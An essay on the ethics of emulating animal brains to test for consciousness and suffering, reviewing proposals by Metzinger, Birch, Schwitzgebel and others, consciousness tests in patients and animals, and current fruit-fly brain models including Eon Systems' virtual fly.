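The danger is so large because software is easy to copy. Metzinger, in *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, warns of "cascades of copies", in which conscious systems multiply rapidly on a vast scale. In the earlier invented example, an emulated fly had a 20% chance of being sentient. If laboratories and hobbyists ran a million copies of it, the expected number of sentient flies would be 200,000. But the copies would run the same program on the same kind of machine, so probably either all of them would be sentient or none would, which means a 20% chance that a million flies could suffer. Running more copies would increase the number of flies that might suffer without reducing that 20% chance.

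How much this matters depends partly on one's attitude to risk. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) describe a choice between a certain loss of 10 units and a 1% chance of losing 500. The expected loss from the gamble is only 5 units, so someone who goes by expected loss will take the chance, while a strictly precautionary person will accept the certain loss to rule out the worst outcome. Metzinger seems closer to the second attitude, and he thinks the probability is unknown, so he couldn't calculate an expected loss anyway.

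Birch doesn't endorse the ban but illustrates its appeal well with the example of chicken farming. Stopping farmers from breeding very fast-growing chickens and raising them in huge warehouses would have been fairly easy in the 1950s and is extremely difficult now.

Birch's main objection to the ban is that nobody can say which AI research it should cover, because nobody knows which systems risk being sentient. This objection is much weaker against a ban on animal emulations. Birch writes that a ban limited to research with a clear path to a sentience candidate would still cover anyone who emulates, neuron by neuron, an animal that is a sentience candidate. He also sees little commercial value in emulating animal nervous systems, so banning it would cost industry much less than banning language models.

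According to Metzinger, a system can suffer only if it meets four conditions, so blocking any one of them would prevent suffering. The system must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own. Some of the states in that model must be negative, meaning that the system wants them to end. And it must experience those states as real, without being aware that they are representations, so that it can't distance itself from them. An engineer designing an AI system from scratch might manage to leave out the self-model, but someone emulating a mouse can't do this without giving up fidelity, because the point is to copy whatever the mouse has.

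Defenders of testing on animal emulations can reply that stopping this work could make the first human emulation more dangerous. If governments banned animal emulations and somebody later emulated a human anyway, they would be relying on consciousness tests that nobody had tried on any emulation.

This is a good reply to a ban on animal work alone, but Metzinger's ban would cover human emulations too. To use the reply against him, the defender has to argue that the ban would fail or expire, and both are plausible. Metzinger admits that it would be dishonest to assume that most of his recommendations can be realised in time, and he names the ban among the least realistic. The ban would also end in 2050 unless governments renewed it. Schons guesses that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s, although a ban on the smaller projects would presumably delay it.

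Metzinger thinks we have a duty to reduce our ignorance about artificial suffering during his proposed ban, which would last until 2050, and he asks the European Union to fund neurobiological and computational models of it. He acknowledges that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering may be what first produces it. A distress experiment on an emulated fly would be a clear example. Little would be lost under the ban if researchers can learn enough from theory and living animals. Otherwise, someone will eventually have to create a being that might suffer in order to learn how to recognise its suffering, and the ban would only postpone this.

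Metzinger credits Magnus Vinding, a writer on the ethics of suffering, with identifying another risk. People who understand what suffering looks like in a computer could use that knowledge to cause it more efficiently. For example, a sadist could use a reliable distress test to adjust an emulation until the reading was as high as possible. A test developed without any emulations would carry the same risk, so this is more a reason to be careful with the results than to avoid animal emulations in particular.

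### Beings whose status is in dispute

Even if an emulation never suffers, people may not know how to treat it. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) advise against creating an AI system if it is unclear whether the system would deserve moral consideration similar to a human's. They call this the Design Policy of the Excluded Middle.

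Their reason is that either way of treating such a system could go terribly wrong. For example, rescuers at a fire might be able to save either six robots or five people. If they treat the robots as equals, they may let five people die for machines that feel nothing, but if they don't, they may leave six beings to burn who matter just as much as the people do. It would be better never to have built the robots than to face that choice. Schwitzgebel and Garza think caution is especially reasonable here because creating such systems is optional, and not creating them is unlikely to lead to anything too horrible.

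As written, the policy doesn't apply to an emulated fly, since hardly anyone thinks a fly deserves the same consideration as a human. Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure whether a similar policy should cover AI systems with roughly the moral status of a nonhuman vertebrate, such as a fish or a mouse, because people disagree so widely about what they owe those animals. But the reasoning extends easily to animals, and the extended policy conflicts directly with the case for testing animal emulations. Researchers would choose these emulations because people disagree about what they feel, and therefore about their moral status.

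Choosing another species wouldn't avoid the conflict. Very few people doubt that living mice are sentient, but the sentience of an emulated mouse would remain disputed as long as people disagree about functionalism. The extended policy would therefore rule out faithful emulations of every animal that might be sentient until that disagreement was resolved.

The best answer comes from Schwitzgebel and Garza themselves, who say that their policy would be less restrictive if people could shrink "the middle", and that it is imperative to study consciousness so that developers can recognise when they are about to create a being of unclear status. A defender of animal testing could say that emulated flies serve this purpose, because creating a few animals of disputed status would spare anyone from later having to create a human whose status is disputed. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe their policies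 as guidelines that can have exceptions, and this could be one. The dilemma is also milder for a fly than for a robot that might be a person. Giving an emulated fly the benefit of the doubt might mean a better virtual environment and fewer shocks, but it wouldn't normally mean letting a human die.

This answer works only if testing narrows the range of beings whose moral status is disputed. Schwitzgebel and Garza aren't optimistic that people will soon resolve the puzzles about AI consciousness. If philosophers are still arguing about emulated flies after ten years of experiments, researchers will have created many beings of disputed status without settling the status of any others.

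### Conditions instead of a ban

Birch builds his position on a duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering, whether intentionally or through recklessness or negligence. He counts suffering as gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible or if the precautions against it are less than proportionate. So researchers whose distress test hurts an emulated fly haven't breached this duty if the test is defensible and they took proportionate precautions.

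In Birch's framework, it is reckless or negligent to create a risk of suffering for a sentience candidate without considering what precautions would be proportionate. He would count a faithful emulation of an adult insect or a mouse as a candidate, so a laboratory would have to consider precautions even if nobody had proved that emulations feel anything.

Birch wants an informed and inclusive democratic process, such as a citizens' panel, to decide which precautions are proportionate, rather than leaving laboratories to decide for themselves. The panel would ask whether a proposed precaution is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, reasonably necessary, and consistent with how society handles other cases. A precaution isn't reasonably necessary if another permissible measure would reduce the risk enough while doing less harm. A ban on animal emulations would have trouble meeting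 this requirement, because it would give up the benefits that Birch expects from emulation research, and he thinks licensing might reduce the risk enough without this loss.

Under his proposal, anyone trying to create an artificial sentience candidate would need a licence and would have to follow a code of good practice. He suggests that the code should require them to:

- explain in writing how the potential benefits may balance the risks;
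- submit that explanation to an independent panel;
- publish immediately any behaviour that would count as a marker of sentience in an animal;
- disclose how many candidates they are creating, and of what kinds.

The publication requirement would help improve consciousness tests even if nobody emulated an animal for that purpose. If a company emulated a fish to study swimming, and the fish started giving up food to avoid a simulated injury, the company would have to publish that behavior.

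Birch's framework can support a ban instead of licensing. He thinks a ban on octopus farming would be proportionate, because octopus farms are very unlikely to meet reasonable expectations about welfare. He also thinks Metzinger's ban deserves serious discussion, and calls the choice between that ban and licensing a difficult judgement. He leans towards licensing because he believes the research could have significant benefits. Someone who accepted his framework but thought no precaution could make severe distress tests acceptable could argue for banning those tests while licensing other work on emulations.

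Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that nearly everything in Birch's framework depends on what counts as proportionate, and that Birch leaves this to a panel of members of the public. They doubt that such a panel could learn enough of the science, and expect it to favour established human interests. To show how large this bias could be, they imagine a panel that represents each species according to its numbers, its chance of being sentient and its degree of sentience. If insects had a 10% chance of having a millionth of a human's sentience, the panel would need about a hundred representatives of insects for each representative of humans. A real panel would have no representatives of insects unless it chose to include them, and it would probably sympathise even less with emulated insects than with living ones. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong concede that leaving the decision to politicians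 or scientists, holding a general vote, and doing nothing are unappealing too.

They also point out that "erring on the side of caution" can mean opposite things. If a runaway trolley is about to kill either your neighbour or a colony of ten million ants, it isn't obvious which choice is the cautious one. Similarly, refusing to emulate flies is a precaution for the flies, while testing emulated flies is a precaution for any people emulated later. Since both are precautions, the two sides still have to argue about how much each risk matters.

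### Existing only to be tested

An animal emulation made for testing exists only because somebody wanted a test subject. Unlike a human volunteer, it can't agree to the experiment, and others will get most of the benefit.

Both complaints apply equally to ordinary animal research. Breeders produce laboratory mice for experiments they can't consent to and rarely benefit from. Someone who accepts this can't object to emulated test animals merely because they don't consent, though someone who rejects all harmful animal research can consistently reject both. Research on emulated animals might even help their own kind slightly more, because a good distress test would protect later animal emulations as well as human ones.

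An emulated animal could have a much worse life than a laboratory mouse. Between experiments, the mouse eats, sleeps and explores its cage. If researchers restore an emulated mouse to the moment before a shock, record its response and shut it down, that copy may exist for only a few seconds, most of them unpleasant. Schwitzgebel and Garza advise developers to avoid anything that is heinous according to a well-regarded moral theory. Their examples include creating an AI system whose life contains much more suffering than joy, with no compensating benefit elsewhere. Researchers would say that their tests protect later emulations, but a badly designed test would offer little protection and be very hard to defend. They could let each copy run on afterwards in pleasant surroundings, but this would use more computing time and would make up for the shock only if the emulation can feel pleasure too.

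A laboratory that creates an emulated mouse may owe it more care for having created it. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that people would probably owe more to human-like AI systems they had created than to human strangers, much as parents have special obligations to their children. If anything similar holds for animals, the laboratory can't justify taking less care of the mouse on the grounds that it owes its existence to the experiment.

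Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, focuses on how much power the creators would have. The paper counts one being as vulnerable to another if it needs something to flourish that only the other can provide and is free to withhold. Emulations fit this definition almost perfectly, because anyone with access to the computer can change or erase them. Airline passengers also depend on other people for their lives, but they choose to board the plane, whereas nobody can ask an emulation beforehand whether it wants to exist on these terms.

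Chomanski thinks creating such a being can still be permissible, depending on how people are likely to treat it. In one thought experiment, every stray kitten and puppy in a city is going to die before its nervous system has developed enough for anything to feel good or bad. A genie offers to save them by placing them with willing families. Accepting is clearly fine if everyone can be relied on to act justly, and clearly wrong if people enjoy cruelty. Real people are somewhere in between, so the answer depends on whether institutions give them good reasons to behave well.

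The genie's offer supports creating emulated pets better than it supports creating emulated test animals. The offer is attractive because the families want to look after the kittens. A laboratory that studies distress upsets its animals as part of the work, however kindly it otherwise treats them.

Chomanski rejects a complete ban, partly because it could drive the work onto black markets run by unscrupulous people, but has little faith in the usual protections. There is little solid evidence that research review boards protect subjects. The main animal welfare law in the United States excludes rats and mice, the animals researchers use most, and some scholars think the authorities don't properly enforce it for the animals it does cover. Human emulations might be able to earn money and contract with companies to protect them, which emulated mice couldn't do.

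Chomanski therefore suggests letting other people sue on behalf of abused animal emulations and keep some of the damages. This would give them a financial interest in looking for abuse and in finding it, though companies that insured the laboratories might work to prevent it.

A court hearing such a case would have to decide whether the emulation had suffered, which Chomanski expects to be exceedingly difficult for emulated animals. Without a test for distress, the court would have to rely on rules about what the researchers did, such as a limit on the strength and number of simulated shocks. An inspector could check the laboratory's records against that limit without knowing what the animal felt. Researchers could adopt such limits before they had a reliable test, but they would have to guess how strict to make them.

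## The case for using living animals and consenting people instead

Researchers may be able to improve tests for distress without emulating any animals. They could instead study animals that already exist, and people who can agree to an experiment beforehand and describe it afterwards. If these subjects can provide the evidence, researchers don't have to create a new being that might suffer.

Experiments on living animals can hurt them too, but some relevant ones are mild. Watching an octopus sleep, for example, doesn't harm it.

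### Which animals, and when

The iterative natural kind strategy starts with people who can report their experiences and moves outwards to less familiar populations, but it leaves open when to include animals. In *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals* (2024), Brown, Paul and Birch argued for including a wide range of animals in the first phase. The strategy depends on seeing which tests agree with one another, which is easier with many tests and many kinds of subject. Researchers already have many tests for animals and can repeat them on different species and on both young and adult animals.

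Brown and colleagues sort these tests into five groups:

- learning that seems to involve consciousness, such as linking two events separated by a gap, or working towards a goal;
- decisions that combine feelings with other information, such as whether extra food is worth touching a hot dispenser;
- signs of mental simulation, such as planning, remembering a particular event, or looking down each arm of a maze before choosing one;
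- metacognition, meaning some grasp of what one knows, which an animal might show by skipping the trials it finds hard;
- sleep that resembles human dreaming sleep, which in octopuses comes with changing skin patterns.

Researchers can combine many of these tests with methods that separate conscious from unconscious perception. Negro and Mudrik's *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases* describes one such method, in which a cue in one place signals that a reward will appear in another. An animal that learns this rule reacts faster after a cue it can see clearly, but not after one that flashes too briefly for it to see consciously. Brown and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind on rhesus monkeys. The method is attractive because researchers can compare conscious and unconscious perception within a single animal.

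Brown and colleagues were responding to a chart by Bayne's team of which tests might work on which populations. The team listed the magnetic-pulse test as possible for AI systems and for xenobots (tiny living machines built from frog cells), but not for birds. It also rated command following as more promising for AI than for monkeys. Brown and colleagues took the chart to imply that researchers should study AI and coma patients before other animals, which they called "a massive misstep".

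Bayne, Seth and colleagues reply in *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy* that they never meant to leave animals until last. The chart was about where each test could be used, and they had already grouped our close animal relatives with infants and unresponsive patients, well ahead of AI. But the misreading is understandable, since their own caption calls the chart's levels a "provisional order of validation".

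Bayne and colleagues mainly argue that researchers have to start with people who can report their experiences. Every test on Brown's list, they say, was first validated in humans. For example, we associate certain eye movements during sleep with experience only because people have reported their dreams. Octopuses can show a similar kind of sleep, but studying them alone couldn't have shown us what it means. Bayne and colleagues also ask which animals Brown and colleagues would include in the first phase. Few people would include placozoans, flat sea animals without neurons, so even a "wide range" of animals needs a boundary.

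The two teams disagree less than they seem to. Both think researchers can make real progress on these tests, should treat consciousness as a natural kind, and need to study animals to find its boundaries. A laboratory could easily study people and monkeys in the same year. Which comes first matters mainly when the results conflict, because researchers then have to decide which to trust, and it seems hard to justify trusting the results from monkeys, which can't report what they experienced, over those from people.

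Living animals are also poorly suited to showing that a test is too easy to pass. Irvine rejects a test because *C. elegans* passes it. Negro and Mudrik object that this is circular, since the test was supposed to help us find out whether creatures like worms are conscious. To learn whether a test wrongly passes unconscious subjects, researchers need some subjects that are clearly unconscious.

### People who can report afterwards

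Anaesthesia lets researchers run a test on the same person while conscious and while unconscious, and check whether the results differ. Anaesthetics also work on animals, but an animal can't confirm on waking that it felt nothing.

Sleep is useful because dream reports can reveal a test's false negatives. Someone who is dreaming usually ignores instructions, so they would fail a command-following test, but they may wake up and describe a vivid experience. The magnetic-pulse test works better for dreams, because a dreaming brain's response to the pulse can be about as complex as a waking brain's.

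Reports have gaps too, because a patient who remembers nothing after an operation may have felt nothing, or may have felt something and forgotten it. This is a particular problem for research on distress, since an experience can be terrible and leave no memory. Researchers can partly avoid it by working with volunteers who are awake. Unlike a mouse or an emulated mouse, a volunteer can agree to mildly painful heat, rate how much it hurts and stop whenever they like.

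Patients with brain injuries usually can't consent for themselves, so a relative or another representative consents for them, but some of these patients have provided striking evidence about consciousness tests. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state (awake but showing no sign of awareness) for five months after a severe brain injury. According to *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, she passed a test that involved imagining tennis on request.

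*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) collected results from similar tests on 353 adults at six centres. Patients had brain scans, recordings from electrodes on the scalp or, in about a third of cases, both. Of the 241 patients who didn't visibly respond to commands, 60 (25%) responded in their brain activity. Some of these 241 had shown other signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Among the patients whom examiners had classed as unconscious, roughly 28 of 140 (20%) responded in their brain activity, calculated from the published percentages.

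The other 112 patients did visibly respond to commands or speak intelligibly, so their results indicate how often the test misses conscious people. Only 43 of them (38%) passed. The same centres had tested small groups of healthy volunteers, of whom 70% to 100% passed. Bodien and colleagues think the test may demand more memory and concentration than following a bedside command, because patients have to keep imagining for minutes.

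A doctor who relied on the healthy volunteers' results would badly misread a failed test. Suppose a patient has an even chance of being conscious and the test has a specificity of 98%, as in the earlier example. If its sensitivity were 85%, the middle of the range for healthy volunteers, a failed test would lower the probability of consciousness to about 13%. If its sensitivity is 38%, a failed test lowers the probability only to about 39%. Sensitivity differs this much even among humans, so nobody should assume that the test's error rates would stay the same on an emulation.

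The study also casts doubt on identifying good tests by checking which ones agree. When patients had both a scan and an electrode recording, the results matched barely more often than by chance, although both methods tested for responses to commands. Bodien and colleagues suggest that the patients' awareness may have fluctuated, or that the methods measure different things.

Some patients recover enough to tell researchers what a test missed. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a study in which three patients with severe brain injuries showed no response in a scanner when asked to imagine movements. One of them later recovered and reported that she had understood the task and tried to do it. Her report, which no animal could have given, is very good evidence that the test produced a false negative.

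Recovery alone is weaker evidence of consciousness. Hawkins cites research in which seemingly unaware patients who passed a command-following test were over four times as likely as those who failed to be functionally independent a year after their injury. Functionally independent meant they could manage at least eight hours a day without a caregiver. But a less damaged brain may be more likely both to pass and to heal, so this doesn't prove that the patients who passed were already conscious. Many patients who pass will never be able to say whether they were conscious, since about 60% of them don't regain even partial independence.

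This evidence from people is especially relevant to human emulation because an emulated human would have human neural organisation. But a test that works on people might not work on an emulation, and studies of sleepers and patients cannot show whether experience survives the change from living tissue to a computer.

### Replacing part of a volunteer's brain

Susan Schneider (2016) has proposed a "chip test" to find out whether a microchip's material can support consciousness. Surgeons would replace a part of the brain responsible for some aspect of consciousness with a microchip while the patient stays awake. If part of the patient's visual field disappears, the patient will probably notice and say so. A single failure might only mean that the chip was badly made, but if engineers kept failing for years, we might conclude that the material can't support consciousness. If nothing disappears,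 the material is suitable in principle.

The result would apply only to systems that use the same kind of chip, and even those systems might lack the right organisation for consciousness. Organisation should be less of a problem for a faithful human emulation than for other AI systems, because its makers would be copying one that already supports consciousness. Surgeons could also keep replacing parts of the patient's brain, with the patient checking for changes at each step, until no biological brain remained. Negro and Mudrik note that nobody can carry out the chip test yet.

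Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that replacing part of a person's brain with a chip and asking what they experience wouldn't show whether the chip supports consciousness, even if someone could do it. They imagine a brain region that normally hosts the experience of thirst. When the person checks whether they are thirsty, other parts of the brain send a signal to this region and get one back. Surgeons then replace the region with a chip that sends back the same signals. Because the rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, the person will sincerely report feeling thirsty, even if the experience has gone. The person would almost certainly give this report either way, so it is very little evidence that the experience remains.

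Schneider considers a related worry, that someone might design a sham chip to fool the patient. She replies that this would take a lot of extra engineering and that we would hopefully know about it. But Udell and Schwitzgebel's objection applies even without deception, because if engineers honestly tried to copy the region's signals and succeeded, the patient could give the same misleading report.

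Schneider also expects that real chips probably won't match brain tissue exactly, in which case the patient's report might well change. If it did, researchers couldn't tell whether the patient had lost an experience because of the chip's material or because the chip functioned slightly differently. A reader of Schneider's post added that the missing experience might still be going on inside the chip, cut off from the patient. Schwitzgebel, who runs the blog, agreed that the test can therefore only count in favour of a chip.

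It is also unclear who would need the test. People who trust a patient with a chip have little reason to distrust a full upload that says it is conscious, so they don't need the surgery. People who distrust the upload should be nearly as suspicious of a patient with 90% of their brain replaced, and it isn't clear at what earlier stage they should believe the patient. Udell and Schwitzgebel see a more modest use for the procedure. Replacing a brain gradually might reveal whether the chips reproduce its internal organisation, even if outward behaviour doesn't, which would make the procedure a useful check on fidelity.

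Masataka Watanabe, a neuroscientist at the University of Tokyo, proposes replacing half the brain. Each hemisphere handles the opposite half of the visual field. Surgeons sometimes cut the connections between the hemispheres to treat severe epilepsy, and cutting enough of them seems to leave the patient with two separate streams of consciousness. This suggests that each hemisphere can produce visual experience by itself and that the connections normally unite the two.

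On the website of his laboratory at the University of Tokyo, Watanabe explains how to use this as a test. Surgeons would cut the connections in a volunteer and insert a thin sheet with electrodes on both sides. The cut nerve fibres would grow onto the sheet, which would pass signals between the living hemisphere and an artificial one. If the volunteer then experienced the half of the visual field that the machine handles, Watanabe thinks we would have to conclude that the machine was conscious.

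The thirst objection seems to apply here too, because an unconscious machine might send signals that make the volunteer report seeing things. Watanabe (2014), in *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis*, answers that if the machine is conscious, the volunteer should be able to tell apart two objects on the machine's side even when the information crossing the interface doesn't distinguish them. He accepts that this would violate the known laws of physics. Without such a violation, a living hemisphere that receives the same signals for both objects has no basis for describing them differently. If the signals do differ, an unconscious machine could have sent them.

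Watanabe proposes that consciousness consists of chaotic fluctuations in neural activity, and that fluctuations in one hemisphere influence the other without carrying information in the usual sense. He suggests testing this on laboratory animals. Researchers would replace the connections between an animal's two living hemispheres with an artificial link that can filter out the fluctuations, then have the animal match objects shown on its left and right. If the animal succeeded only when the link let the fluctuations through, Watanabe would count that as strong support for his hypothesis. That result would be surprising, but it would show only that the fluctuations help with matching, and a brain signal could do that without being an experience.

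Watanabe's test would also create a new candidate patient. In *Creating Conscious Machines* (2024), Watanabe wants to reconstruct the wiring of a dead person's brain and train the resulting model until its activity resembles that of a living one. In Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness* (2022), he estimates that the interface hardware could be ready in a decade or so if all goes well, and regards tuning the artificial network as the real challenge. He would tune it until consciousness had probably emerged. Before connecting a volunteer, researchers would therefore have made something that might suffer and is modelled on a human brain, which seems worse than starting with an emulated fly.

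### Asking an emulated person

One could argue for emulating a human before emulating any animal that might be sentient. A mouse can't agree to be emulated, and an emulated mouse can't explain what is wrong with it, but a person might do both. Sandberg's suggestion that we may need to ask an emulated human whether software can suffer gives this argument some support. His suggestion isn't a proposal to start with humans, though, and according to Live Science, scientists will probably try animals first.

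Consent would be worth less here than in an ordinary medical trial, because the person who consents may not be the person who lives with the result. Practical Ethics' *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* examines this problem for a version of Watanabe's procedure that ends in a full upload. Surgeons would connect each of the patient's two living hemispheres to an artificial one, and later connect the two artificial hemispheres to each other. That could leave three separate minds, none of them strictly identical to the original patient, much as neither identical twin is the embryo that split to form them.

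If an emulation is a different individual, the volunteer is consenting on someone else's behalf. The volunteer is unusually well qualified to do so, since the emulation would share their memories and values. Researchers could also ask the emulation once it was running, but by then it could refuse to continue but not to be created.

Volunteers might also misunderstand what they were agreeing to. A researcher quoted by the McGovern Institute warns that people could hurt themselves by giving up their health or agency to build a digital model that isn't really "them". Someone with a terminal illness who hopes to survive as an upload would be especially vulnerable to this mistake.

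Testimony could fail because a poor emulation might suffer and be unable to tell anyone. Sandberg told Gizmodo that an emulation might be "unable to express its wishes", which would leave it in much the same position as patients whose awareness doctors miss. Skipping animal emulations would make this more likely, because many technical faults would first be discovered in the emulation of a human volunteer. Davy Deng, an MIT doctoral student who is trying to build digital brains of small animals, told the McGovern Institute that the most promising and scientifically grounded path involves studying a small worm.

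A faithful emulation, however, would report pain whether or not it felt any. Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner tried to address a similar problem in another test for AI systems. They would prevent the system from learning how humans talk about consciousness, then ask it questions such as whether it could survive the permanent deletion of its program. Udell and Schwitzgebel doubt that passing would prove much even then. An emulated adult couldn't take this test fairly because it would start with a lifetime of human conversation in its memory.

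An emulated person's testimony would still be valuable to people who already accept that a faithful emulation is conscious. They could ask the emulated person where it hurts or whether they want to stop, and compare the answers with the results of a distress test. If functionalism is true, this could help calibrate tests for which states are unpleasant. But people who doubt that software can feel anything would learn nothing from the answers about whether functionalism is true.

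Short of emulating a human, none of this research would let anyone observe a whole digital nervous system. Animals, sleepers and patients all have biological brains. The chip test is most trustworthy early on, when nearly all of the patient's brain is still living tissue, and Watanabe's volunteer would still have a living hemisphere. Researchers could develop tests whose results agree well in people and monkeys without knowing how well any of them works on an emulation. For instance, every emulation that moves normally might pass a test, or all emulations might fail it because it measures something that only tissue has.

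## What a study of an emulated fly could measure

Researchers need something close to an emulation to find out how a consciousness test works on one. The fruit fly is currently the best candidate because researchers have mapped its whole nervous system and can compare a model with decades of experiments on living flies. Existing models, though partial, give some idea of what a study could measure and what difficulties it would face.

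### A brain of identical neurons

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a very simple model of the adult fly brain. All 127,400 neurons follow the same rule. A neuron's voltage rests at −52 millivolts. Signals from excitatory neurons push it up and signals from inhibitory neurons push it down, with a larger push if the two cells share more connections. The voltage then drifts back towards its resting level, but if it first reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, resets and signals other neurons. The researchers took nearly all the settings from the wiring map and earlier research, and adjusted only one number, the size of the push per connection.

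The modellers switched on some neurons in the model and observed which others fired. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. In every run, switching on the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. After the modellers shuffled the connection strengths at random, this happened in only 1 run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's particular wiring.

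They then tested the model against living flies, each engineered so that a red light switches on one type of neuron, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted that 11 of the 106 types they tried would move it, and 10 of those did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not move it, but 4 of them did. Including these, they could check 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% were correct.

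That figure makes the model look a little better than it is, because only 14 of the 106 types moved the proboscis. Answering "no" every time would have been right for 87% of them. As a test for neurons that move the proboscis, the model had a sensitivity of 71% (10 of 14) and a specificity of 99% (91 of 92). In the other experiments its accuracy was 84%, which is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number.

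The model also predicted that a poorly understood group of taste neurons would discourage feeding, although other researchers had suggested that these neurons attract flies to slightly salty food. It predicted that their effect would be too weak to stop a fly from eating very concentrated sugar, while bitter-sensing neurons would stop it even then. Experiments on living flies confirmed these predictions.

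The model does worse where its simplifications matter. For example, all its neurons are silent until someone stimulates the network, so an inhibitory neuron often has nothing to inhibit. In living flies, activating an inhibitory cell type called Phantom extends the proboscis, perhaps because Phantom silences a second inhibitory cell that was suppressing the movement. In the model, the second cell is already silent, so activating Phantom has no effect.

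### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that hopes to upload people, connected this brain model to a simulated body. In the company's video, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. Michael Andregg, the chief executive, said in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that it had "91% behavior accuracy".

Andregg didn't define this figure, and according to The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), the company's later technical post doesn't explain it either. It is probably the 91% from Shiu and colleagues, since Eon used their model and Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering. If so, it is the share of the model's predictions that were correct, on questions such as whether a certain type of neuron makes a fly extend its proboscis. It doesn't measure anything the virtual body did, so it doesn't mean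 that the virtual fly can do 91% of what a living fly does.

The technical post, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious than the announcement. Every 15 milliseconds, the brain model receives signals about what the body is touching and tasting, and the software reads the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain. A living fly has more than 1,000 such neurons. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron the software reads affects the fly's speed or turning, and controllers already trained to imitate real flies control the leg movements.

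This makes the video weak evidence about the brain model. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could produce much the same video by making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained a separate network to turn the worm model's signals into leg movements. The virtual fly could walk, though worms have no legs. Srinivas Turaga, who works on fly brains at the Janelia Research Campus, said it was unclear whether Eon's model was any more accurate than a random network.

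Shiu partly agreed. He told The Transmitter that the virtual fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg told The Verge that he stood by the word "uploaded" but said there are different levels of uploading.

Andregg has also become bolder about what the fly experiences. In the announcement he wrote that nobody knows, but that Eon takes the possibility of experience seriously and is working to give the fly "a rich environment, not just a test box". He later told The Verge that his group thinks the fly is "conscious in a limited sense, it can smell, see, taste, etc."

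These are poor reasons to think the fly is conscious. Eon Systems itself describes the activity in the visual system as "somewhat decorative", because it has little effect on what the fly does. The fly tastes sugar only in the sense that certain neurons fire when its body touches sugar, which is no more evidence of experience than nociception is of pain. Mineault writes just as definitely that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Neither side cites a consciousness test that anyone has run on a virtual fly.

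### What the models leave out

Eon's model has no nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In a living fly, the cord's roughly 15,000 neurons turn a command such as "walk forward" into coordinated movements of six legs. The male fly map that Januszewski and Jain announced in September 2026 has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, including those in the cord. A model built from it could in principle move a body without prebuilt walking controllers. Mineault calls the cord a potential game changer for simulations, but adds that turning sensation into movement through intact wiring is still a research problem.

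A more complete map won't fill the other gaps in these models. Their connections never change, so they can't learn. They leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond when an animal is hungry, sleepy or aroused. Every neuron has the same electrical properties, and the models include no other kinds of cell. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody yet knows which of these details a faithful emulation needs.

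Several of the most interesting markers therefore can't be tested. A model that can't learn will fail every test of learning, and one without internal states can't become sleepy. These failures would result from what the modellers left out, so they wouldn't be evidence that a faithful emulation would feel nothing.

Researchers can look for anatomical markers of consciousness, such as particular nerve pathways, directly on the map of the fly's brain. Any model that copies the map will have the same pathways, so researchers learn nothing more about these markers by running it.

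Current models can show immediate reactions, such as feeding, grooming and perhaps pulling away from heat. They can also combine good and bad signals in simple ways, which matters for one of the markers.

### Pain, sleep and learning in living flies

Before trying a marker on an emulation, researchers need to know how living flies do on the same test.

Some people with nerve damage feel pain from things that wouldn't normally hurt. Khuong, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization*, looked for something similar in flies by putting them on a hot plate and counting their attempts to escape. At 42°C, which can kill a fly within minutes, each fly tried to escape about three times a minute. At 38°C, healthy flies hardly tried. The team then amputated the right middle leg of some flies. Nothing changed for two days, but by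 the fifth day the injured flies were trying to escape at 38°C as well. This hypersensitivity peaked after about a week and lasted more than three weeks. The injured flies moved about as fast as the healthy ones, so they weren't just more active. Each condition had nine groups of ten flies.

Khuong and colleagues also traced the cause. After the injury, signals from sensory neurons killed inhibitory cells in the nerve cord that normally dampen the response to heat. About 40% of these cells were gone within a week. Injured flies didn't become hypersensitive when the team genetically prevented the cells from dying. The team also made uninjured flies hypersensitive by reducing the heat-sensing neurons' ability to receive inhibitory signals.

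Prokhorenko and Smyth (2026), in *Astrocyte store-operated calcium entry is required for centrally mediated neuropathic pain*, found the same hypersensitivity in groups of at least 43 flies. Their uninjured flies went through the same anaesthesia without losing a leg, and they scored the videos without knowing which flies were injured. They also found that the effect depends on astrocytes, a type of support cell in the nervous system. When they blocked one route by which calcium enters these cells, injured flies hardly jumped at 38°C. Uninjured flies with the same block still jumped at 42°C, so the block hadn't stopped flies from sensing heat.

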